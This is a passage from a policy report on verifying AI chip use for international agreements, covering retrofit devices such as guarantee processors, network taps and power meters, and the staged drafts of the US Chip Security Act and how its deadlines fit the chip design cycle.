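The enclosure could surround one chip, a server or a whole rack. A larger enclosure is easier to design, but technicians would need to open it more often. Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model suggest about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about every 29 days, and an eight-GPU server about every nine months. Some failures need only a restart, and a rack could include spare GPUs, but inspectors would still need to supervise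 many repairs.

In April 2025, four tamper-responsive security processors from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that physical defences are harder to verify after the fact than firmware or a chip's logical design. Rival states may therefore have to design the enclosure together.

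### What the guarantee processor can see

The guarantee processor's evidence depends on where it connects to the machine. The table gives the main options for existing hardware.

| Position | What it could observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spare expansion slot | The AI chip's memory | The owner could alter the data on its way to the slot |
| Server management module | Power use, and possibly the chip's memory | It is not on the main data path, so false readings are easier to feed it |
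| Network card | Data passing between servers, and possibly the chip's memory | It misses data that stays inside a server or rack |
| Control processor inside the AI chip | Almost everything the chip does | The manufacturer has to sign the new firmware |

Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card. Large training runs have to send data between servers, and other companies can make replacement cards. Amazon already uses its own. A guarantee processor on the card could also block traffic, making the card an "interlock" that the owner can't simply bypass.

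However, the network card handles only a small part of the chip's data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory and up to 900 with neighbouring GPUs, but about 128 with the wider network. To check a calculation inside the server, the guarantee processor would have to read the GPU's memory and repeat a random sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be as fast as one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell chip, so that it could check that unit's work.

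Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, but its confidential-computing mode blocked this access when Petrie and Aarne wrote. An independent monitor therefore could not read a GPU's memory directly in the mode that best protects the GPU from its owner. An outside team would need Nvidia to remove this restriction.

### Counting the work behind a model

A treaty might limit the number of operations used to train a model. Adding up the work of thousands of chips is difficult because they constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a list of every chip that could have contributed to the data it holds and the number of operations each chip has done. The processor sends this list with any data it transmits. The receiver adds new chips to its own list and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher of the two operation counts.

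For example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. Chip A's list shows 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. If the chips passed on only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The full list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips exchange.

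A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping a run, exporting the partly trained model and importing it again as new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could refuse large imports until their hashes had been on record for three months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27, and the waits between them would add more than two years.

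The guarantee processor could use the same records to report computation or to limit it. It could sign a statement such as "this model used fewer than 10^26 operations" without revealing the exact figure, or it could stop the chip at that threshold. Neither method can detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip searching software for flaws can't determine whether its user plans to repair or exploit them.

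### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the named parties have signed them, for example three states out of five. Slightly adjusting a threshold could require fewer signatures than replacing all the firmware.

If the device only reported on the chip, owners could install rule updates when they liked, because each signed report would show which rules the device had checked. To enforce a limit, the device would need a licence that expires. Each licence would name the oldest acceptable version of the rules, and the chip would stop working if its licence ran out or its rules were too old. Someone could carry the licence into the data centre on a drive, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work and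 more chances for an honest owner's chips to stop working.

Requiring several states' signatures would keep any state from imposing new rules alone, but a group could still shut down a rival's chips by withholding licences. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a basic mode that nobody could revoke, in which chips would run at reduced speed. However, if someone found a flaw in this mode, the states couldn't repair it without the owner's cooperation.

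### Monitoring the network

A network tap copies or inspects the data on a cable and doesn't need access to the AI chip. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that inspectors could fit taps to any AI data centre, either on its external connections or on the cables inside.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the outside links. Outgoing data would go through these steps:

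1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message's header in which the operator could hide information. It uses random numbers that devices from both states generate together.
2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a code.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifying state. The operator stores the full data.
4. Later, the verifying state picks some of the hashes. The operator takes the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work really produces it.

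The two states don't need to trust the same processor, because glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres and let each state watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to change it. As with inspections, checking a random sample of records is enough. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The gateway can show that the data leaving a site came from declared work, but it can't detect a secret job whose results stay there. An operator could also smuggle results out in an AI model's ordinary answers. Tiny rounding differences can change a model's output, so the checkers have to tolerate some mismatches, and an operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each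 could leak 40 megabits per second. That would be enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

That is a worst case, in which every GPU answers users at full speed and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could close most of the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software for one of its leading models. By comparison, faked hardware failures could carry only about one kilobit a day. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and radio transmitters, which the gateway can't detect.

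A tap on the cables between servers could detect a secret job while it was running. But Baker and colleagues list analyzing this traffic as an unsolved problem, because nobody has shown how to use it to confirm that a cluster ran only the job its operator declared.

### Monitoring the power supply

A power meter measures how heavily chips are being used, but it does not show what they are computing. Because it reveals nothing about a model's weights or data, a state might accept it more readily than a network tap.

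Some kinds of work leave a pattern in a site's power use. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, thousands of GPUs paused and restarted together, and power use jumped by tens of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that an operator could hide such a pattern by bringing servers into the job gradually. They also think the operator could make training resemble other work by running it less efficiently, at an extra cost of perhaps 20%, which a state could afford.

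To make disguise harder, they suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code while the operator runs its usual, permitted jobs. The inspectors would record the power and network readings and use them to train software to recognise those jobs. They would need to see code again only if the readings changed. The operator would then have to make a forbidden job look like one of its own permitted jobs on the same machines, which is harder than fooling a general-purpose detector.

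Power readings can also reveal a gap between the declared jobs and the work a site has done. They complement the gateway, because a secret job uses electricity even if it sends nothing out. However, training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so a job declared as 10^25 operations might legitimately have required 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would have to know about such practices before treating a gap as evidence of cheating.

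### Prototypes and tests

By April 2025, a FlexHEG prototype took detailed power measurements, but no one had built a complete device with an enclosure and an interlock. The network gateway exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, around 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues argue that existing network equipment does similar work at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

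The most ambitious test is a European programme run by Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will keep doing their normal work while Lucid adds several devices:

- A management module will start before the host computer, check the firmware of other components and sign the power readings.
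- A programmable network card and a separate traffic controller will monitor and limit the data going in and out.
- An "assurance node" inside the cluster will compare all these signals with a signed description of each job.

The institute will run the attacks, and Lucid won't see the test plan in advance. The attackers will try to falsify power readings, forge attestations, replace firmware chips and send data by hidden routes. Before testing begins, both sides have to agree on how to publish the results, which will be published even if the system fails.

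Lucid has set four targets: to estimate H100 computing work from power use with an error of at most 10%, to detect any unauthorised move of the GPUs, to detect network traffic above the agreed limits, and to repair every serious vulnerability found. It has not reported any results against them.

Even if the project meets the 10% target, the error could matter at a large site. With 16 GPUs, a 10% error is equivalent to the work of fewer than two, but with 100,000 it is equivalent to the work of 10,000, enough for a substantial secret project. Random errors would mostly cancel out across thousands of servers, but an operator who learned how to push every estimate in the same direction could hide work up to the full 10%.

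Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress review in which Amodo found good progress on methods for checking AI work by repeating it, but rated physical security and the secure installation of network taps as not on track.

### How long a retrofit would take

Scher and Thiergart give the most specific estimate, in a report dated November 2024 and posted to a research archive in June 2025. They expected that a device for verifying location, with its own secure processor and enclosure, would take perhaps one to two years to develop and about another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. They gave a range of two to five years for FlexHEG devices in general. They had low confidence in most of their timelines.

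Petrie and Aarne estimated that a fuller FlexHEG system would take two to four years if it proved easy to integrate with current machines. Otherwise, it would have to wait for chip designers to build it in. The main development projects they list would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years in total, and they estimate a budget of $10 million to $100 million. That is a tiny fraction of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies spend on AI chips and data centres, so funding alone need not delay the work.

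The year allowed for production and fitting now looks optimistic. Scher and Thiergart assumed that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, but by the end of 2025 companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If these were all H100s in eight-GPU servers, there would be 2.5 million servers, and four hours of work on each would take 5,000 people a year. The true number of servers is smaller because newer chips count as several H100s, but the total is growing quickly.

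Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning. The field is very unlikely to meet that date, because as of late 2026 it has produced only a simulation, a partial prototype and a 16-GPU test.

### Whether retrofits make new silicon less urgent

The best argument for retrofits is speed. They would take two to three years, about half of the five and a half years that a new silicon feature would need, at current growth rates, to reach 90% of the world's AI computing power. Unlike a new silicon feature, they can also be added to existing chips.

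Added devices are also easier for a rival to accept. Both states could examine a small, open device far more thoroughly than a whole GPU, and could fit the same design to Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. A network card or power meter can work without knowledge of the AI chip's internal design, so neither company would have to reveal much about its circuits.

Someone has to install these devices on every server, including those whose owners want to keep them secret. New chips can get a feature at the factory, and production is concentrated in a few places. Existing chips have to be found first, and Scher and Thiergart expect a search based on declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers to be less reliable than adding features at the factory. A state could declare most of its servers, accept devices on those, and do its secret work on the rest.

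On the declared servers, the device has to survive for years in a building controlled by the owner, who might try to defeat it by running a second power cable past the meter or separating the AI chip from the device. Circuits on the same piece of silicon are much harder to separate. The enclosure is meant to compensate for this, but it is the part that Petrie and Aarne expect a state could defeat.

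How much a retrofit can do also depends on help from the chip's designer. Power meters and network taps need little help from Nvidia. A device that checks calculations needs a trustworthy way to read the GPU's memory, and one that stops forbidden work needs a way to control the chip. Cloud companies that use their own network cards would have to cooperate as well.

Retrofits therefore make new chips less urgent for agreements that need only approximate evidence about location, network traffic or total use. For agreements that need detailed evidence about particular training runs, retrofits mostly change what chip designers have to provide. Nvidia and Huawei could add a protected connection that lets an outside device read memory even in confidential mode, instead of building a complete treaty meter. That would require much less of them, but the connection would still have to be in the design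 before the code freeze.

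## What is gained and lost if the first mandates settle for software

Chip designers are far more likely to include a treaty feature if a law or a large customer calls for it before the code freeze. The first law to call for security features in AI chips may be the Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill that Congress is negotiating as part of its annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Since May 2025 the bill's sponsors have given companies more time and more ways to comply, and weakened the parts that might have led to new hardware.

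### How the bill has changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original version of the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days from the bill becoming law to require location verification on AI chips before export. Within a year, the Secretary would also assess stronger mechanisms, and any that the Secretary found appropriate would become compulsory within another two years.

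Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version and has twice drafted it as an amendment to the defence bill. The first draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), dates from August 2025 and was unfinished. It still contained the drafters' questions in brackets, and it made a report due a year before the assessment the report was meant to summarise. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares with the original. Huizenga offered the second draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in June 2026.

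| | May 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Permit location verification | Enable reliable checks for illegal diversion | Enable reliable checks for illegal diversion |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms due | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
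| If Commerce finds suitable ones | Must require them within 2 more years | Must require them within 2 more years | May require them within 2 more years | May require them within 2 more years |

All four versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. They also share a broad definition of a chip security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The original bill stopped there, but because chips had to be "outfitted" with location verification, visits from inspectors would probably not have been enough. The later versions list acceptable examples. In the June 2026 text, they are:

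- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that no chips are missing, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- other mechanisms that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

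The bill's "attestations" are written assurances from companies, not statements signed by a chip. Commerce would choose which mechanisms to require and could set different rules for different regions and companies.

The June text could therefore be satisfied without even software checks. If Commerce accepted audits and company statements everywhere, no landmark server would have to time a reply. Physical inspections are good evidence when done well, but Rehman points out that the audits only have to be periodic. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive.

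Another change matters more for a treaty on training runs, which would depend on workload verification, or checking what a chip has been computing. The Senate's original bill required the Secretary to examine "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. The August 2025 and June 2026 texts drop both items and require study only of protection against tampering and any other method the Secretary chooses.

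The two House drafts also contain a clause about hardware. In the June version, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware". On a plain reading, this removes any duty to demand new circuits for location checks but doesn't forbid the Secretary to demand them. The clause doesn't mention other features, such as protected usage counters. But a similar clause covers any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. That clause would probably also cover a tamper sensor that disables the chip.

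### Status in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By July the sponsors had found a faster route through the Senate's defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that a package of amendments to that bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

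In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree and that the final text could appear within days.

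The Act is therefore close to becoming law but had not done so by 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final package would have an excellent chance of becoming law. Negotiators can still drop measures before the package is final, and last year Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove another chip bill. The negotiators may also have changed the June text, so its deadlines are only a guide to what the law will require.

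### The deadlines and the chip design cycle

If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to take these steps no later than the dates shown.

| Latest date | Step | What chip designers could have ready |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on mechanisms and research needs | Software and firmware for existing chips |
| 27 September 2027 | Proposed rule | Software and firmware for existing chips |
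| 31 December 2027 | Final rule and first requirement | Software and firmware for existing chips |
| 31 December 2028 | First assessment of stronger mechanisms | New silicon only if its design took two years and began at once |
| 31 December 2030 | Last date to require mechanisms from that assessment | New silicon, if its design began by late 2027 or 2028 |

Companies could meet the first requirement only with software, firmware, audits or written statements, since new silicon takes two to three years. A chip that reached tape-out on the day the bill passed would be on sale by the deadline only if its first version worked, and it would contain only the features its designers had already chosen. Extending the deadline from 180 days to a year gives engineers more time to test firmware, but not enough to develop new circuits. Even a three-year deadline might not lead to new circuits, because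 Commerce would still have to base the first requirement on techniques that were feasible in December 2026.

New silicon could become compulsory in the second stage. The original bill required the Secretary to act within two years. After the change from "shall" to "may", the two-year limit looks more like the point at which an optional power expires. The Secretary would repeat the assessment each year for three years, so the last chance to use that power would end in December 2033.

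A company that waited for the first assessment before starting work on a chip would have two years to finish it by the end of 2030. Chips usually take two to three years, so the company could miss that date by up to a year. Few companies would start before the assessment, because they wouldn't know which features to include or whether Commerce would ever require them.

The June text does contain some encouragement for better mechanisms. Commerce would have to develop incentives for companies to adopt them, support research on them where necessary, and recommend which export controls it could relax for chips that have them. If a secure chip could go to countries where an ordinary one needed a licence, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to build it. But Commerce would only have to make recommendations, and a company deciding what to put in a chip for 2030 couldn't count on the controls being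 relaxed.

So no clause gives a designer a firm reason to start on new silicon. A stronger demand could come from Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the House bill. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. This would require secure hardware if a GPU had to stop working without its licence, but no change to the chip if the licence were only a legal permit for the owner.

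### The dispute over feasibility

When lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November, which Newsroom America summarised, Foster said Nvidia had been much more confident in private. Foster said its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

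Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only witness quoted, so this account alone would be weak evidence. But it fits what engineers have shown in public. Researchers have signed location challenges on H100s, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already collects attestations from newer chips that the company sells. Nvidia's own engineers very likely think they can combine a signed reply with a timer.

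The industry association has a better case on "new" and "untested". No regulator has run timing checks on hundreds of thousands of chips, and nobody knows how many honest data centres would fail them because of bad connections, so the system could be hard to enforce even if it is easy to build. That is a reason for a trial period and well-placed landmarks, but a weaker reason to reject the bill, because recent versions let Commerce accept audits where timing checks don't work.

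The dispute is also only about location. Even if Nvidia is right that it can report which country a chip is in, a treaty negotiator would still not know whether the same chip could keep a record that China would believe.

### The case for software first

AI chips are already being smuggled. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips into China in three months of 2025, and a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. It argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on this scale. It also cites advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that turned up inside Huawei's processors. Location checks would not have helped in that case, and the June text exempts companies that only manufacture chips.

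Delaying a mandate until new silicon is ready would leave enforcement unchanged for about three years. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would add nearly 15 times today's total in that period, all of it in chips without the new feature. Even a mediocre software check could stop more smuggling than an excellent hardware check, because it would cover those chips and the hardware check would cover only later ones.

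Software also suits what lawmakers want to know. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip bills, said exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Faisal reported. In most places, a timing check can identify the country without new circuits. The landmark servers would be cheap for a government, and companies would not have to redesign a product or delay its launch.

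Companies can also add software to chips they have already sold, but the bill makes only limited use of this advantage. Its requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so an H100 that reached Malaysia in 2024 and has stayed with the same owner would not need a check. The June text lets Commerce verify the location of chips exported earlier and demand information about them, but doesn't require it to do so.

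Running a software check would also teach BIS how to run any check. Its staff would have to find out how often compliant owners' chips fail to respond, how quickly owners answer questions and which warnings justify an inspection. They would also need a list linking each chip's key to an owner and a site. A later system with better hardware would need the same list and procedures.

The list could also be useful for a treaty, since inspectors looking for hidden data centres need to know how many chips exist and who received them. Rehman therefore objects that the bill allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep such a record. Records of a chip's first sale are easy to collect at the time, but five years and three resales later, some of the companies involved may no longer exist.

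CSET advises officials to begin flexibly and mandate later. This lets them compare methods before choosing one and drop any that produces too many false alarms. The June text follows the first half of this advice by letting Commerce vary the mechanism by region and company, but its one-year deadline leaves little time to learn from trials before the requirement takes effect. Flexibility also leaves it uncertain what will eventually be compulsory, which matters a lot to a team planning a chip for 2030 but little to a programmer writing firmware.

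### What a software mandate could give up

The most serious objection is that stronger mechanisms could come too late. If growth continues at its current rate and the lead time is three years, states would need to settle the requirements for a treaty feature by about June 2027 to have it in 90% of AI computing power by the end of 2032. Under the June text, Commerce's first assessment of stronger mechanisms could come 18 months after the 2027 deadline.

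If designers started at the end of 2028 instead of June 2027, their chips would arrive 18 months later. Total computing power would grow about fourfold in that time, so there would be about four times as much of it in old chips when the new ones appeared. If designers waited for a binding rule at the end of 2030, there would be about 25 times as much in old chips at current growth, or 11 times as much if growth slowed to a doubling each year. The larger numbers are not forecasts, but a longer delay would add to the stock of chips that will never have the feature.

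A second loss could come from the way companies comply. Nvidia plans to require non-US neocloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, and cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, November 2026). By the time Commerce writes its final rule, many of the companies it wants to check may be using Nvidia's service, and accepting that service would be the easiest choice for everyone.

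It is unclear whether the bill would let Commerce do this. A statement from Nvidia would not qualify as one of the bill's company attestations, because the attesting company has to control the chips' operation, repair and disposal, and Nvidia doesn't run its customers' data centres. The service would qualify as ping-based verification only if it timed replies through a trusted landmark, and Nvidia's documentation doesn't show that it does. Otherwise, Commerce would have to accept the service as one of the "other mechanisms" and decide that it gives significant confidence.

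If Commerce accepted Nvidia's service, a commercial product that Nvidia can change at any time would become the standard for US enforcement. AMD and Google would presumably build separate systems, and inspectors would have to learn each one. A rival state would have no reason to trust any of them. Commerce could avoid much of this by requiring a common format for signed replies and receiving the data directly. It could then replace the service without asking customers to start again.

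The third objection is that a software mandate could remove the demand for anything better. Chip companies rarely add expensive security features unless someone insists. Once a company passes the legal test, it can tell customers and lawmakers that it has dealt with smuggling, and Congress may feel that it has dealt with the problem too.

A software mandate could also lead to stronger hardware. If smugglers publicly defeated the software, lawmakers might demand better hardware and would have evidence about which attacks it must resist. All the published texts from May 2025 to June 2026 require Commerce to estimate what it would cost to defeat candidate mechanisms on a large scale. An honest estimate could justify new silicon well before a public failure did. But skilled smugglers leave few signs of success, so a software check might look effective because it was missing most of the diversion.

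It would be unfair to blame the Chip Security Act for the whole loss, because without it no US law would require treaty hardware and designers would miss the same dates. The objection depends on whether passing a modest bill makes a stronger one less likely. The bill's contents matter a great deal if Congress will pass only one chip security law this decade, but starting with software does much less harm if this law leads to others.

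### The case against an early hardware mandate

A law that required treaty hardware in 2027 would have to describe devices nobody has yet demonstrated, such as on-chip meters and a complete FlexHEG. Legislators could set a goal, such as a counter that the owner cannot reset, but engineers would have to choose a design before outsiders had spent years attacking it.

Mistakes in the design of a silicon root of trust would last as long as the chips, like the boot-code flaw in Nvidia's Tegra processor. Mandating a security block would spread such a flaw to more chips, since every company might use the same design. Competing designs would limit the damage from a single mistake but give a rival state more designs to inspect.

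Metering blocks would add only modest costs because they would need few of a chip's transistors, but a delayed launch would be much more expensive. Foreign buyers could also turn to chips that don't report to Washington. The June text already addresses this risk for much lighter requirements. It would require Commerce to compare foreign and American chips every year, and would let it waive the rules if they placed an "undue burden" on US competitiveness and several other conditions were met. A chip designer would find it hard to rely on a hardware mandate with the same waiver, because Commerce might lift the mandate after the company had paid for the work.

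Distrust abroad is the objection most relevant to a treaty. China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 over features that Congress had only proposed. A year later, as the three chip bills moved towards the defence bill, Beijing denounced the US measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If American law required a tracking circuit in every exported GPU, Chinese officials would have good grounds to see an open root of trust from the same companies as another tracking measure.

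Software has this problem too, as the regulator's reaction in 2025 showed. But it is easier to accept than a circuit, which nobody can remove and few governments could examine. A customer can read an open-source program, monitor what it sends and remove it.

These arguments are strongest against making untested designs compulsory. They are much weaker against writing specifications, paying for prototypes or inviting outsiders to attack the prototypes, since none of these steps commits anyone to a flawed chip.

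### Which losses are recoverable

Both approaches risk losses that a later law could not reverse. The table separates these from the ones that cost only money or effort.

| Loss | More likely with | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise location checks | Software first | Yes, with better firmware and closer landmarks |
| Dependence on a manufacturer's own service | Software first | Yes, but switching costs grow as more customers join |
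| Incomplete records of who received each chip | Either, if record-keeping stays optional | Partly, because later sales hide the trail |
| A chip generation without treaty features | Software alone | Not in those chips, though the next generation can have them |
| Chips smuggled before any check begins | Hardware first | No, except for the few that investigators find |
| A flaw in mandatory silicon | Hardware first | Only in new production |
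| A rival's willingness to accept US hardware | A one-sided hardware mandate | Perhaps, after a long period of openness |

The loss of a chip generation could be partly offset. Network taps and other added devices could supply some of the missing evidence, and states could agree to retire old chips early. But both remedies work only on chips that inspectors can find, and the greatest threat to a treaty comes from chips that a government has hidden and that have no protected record.

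Smuggled chips are a smaller loss by volume, at about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But they matter now, whereas a treaty that needs new silicon may never exist. Getting software checks running is therefore the main concern for anyone who thinks such a treaty unlikely, while missing the 2027 and 2028 design dates is the larger loss for anyone who thinks one likely in the early 2030s.

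### Specifying hardware while the software runs

Both groups can get much of what they want, because software checks and hardware specifications need different people and don't compete for space on a chip. The original Senate bill came close to pursuing both at once. It called for a first assessment of stronger mechanisms a year after enactment and would have required the suitable ones. But its stages would still have run largely one after the other, because designers would have waited for the assessment.

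Commerce could run them side by side under the June text without another law. The deadlines are the latest allowed dates, as Rehman stresses in urging readers to press the department to act sooner. The report due after 210 days must already identify research that would make the mechanisms more robust, and Commerce could attach a draft hardware specification to it. In the example above, the draft would appear at the end of July 2027, about a month after states would need to have settled the requirements.

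Such a draft should probably start with small features that are useful whether or not a treaty follows, such as an open security block with a fast reply circuit, an empty slot for a second public key and a protected connection for outside monitors. A meter that stops the chip is a poor candidate because it is the least developed of these ideas and customers would resist it most.

The specification could describe results instead of circuits. For example, it might require that an owner with a given budget and six months alone with the chip be unable to copy its key. Independent laboratories would attack the first chips, and the rule would become binding only after some of the chips had passed. This takes longer than ordering companies to install a feature, but it reduces the risk of putting a bad design into millions of GPUs.

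Companies would still need a reason to take part before the rule was binding. The August 2025 House draft suggested faster export licences for chips with improved mechanisms. That reward could be worth more to Nvidia than a research grant, and it would cost the government little money. Granting it too early would be risky, since BIS might approve exports to a doubtful buyer because of a feature that smugglers then learned to defeat.

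The weak point of any staged plan is its promise of a second stage. Designers have seen "shall" become "may" and could reasonably expect the requirement to be weakened again. Congress could make the promise more believable by having the hardware requirement take effect on a fixed date unless Commerce reported that no design had passed the tests. Companies would then have to plan for the requirement. But officials under pressure to meet the date might approve a design that wasn't ready.

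An export-control agency is also limited in what it can specify. BIS wants evidence it can trust, which it can get if an American company holds the signing keys. China would want a share of the control and the right to examine the design before the code freeze. The bill, as one would expect, does not provide for consulting foreign governments. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States, which has received most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and is where China would most want to check. Nvidia might put the same circuits in every GPU to avoid making two versions, but American data centres would not have to use them.

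A US specification could cover the security block, the tests and the spare room on the chip, leaving the rules about keys and access for talks between the two governments. If those talks failed, the wasted engineering would cost little compared with what companies already spend on AI chips and data centres. If the talks succeeded but no specification was ready, negotiators would have to wait at least two years for the first suitable chip.
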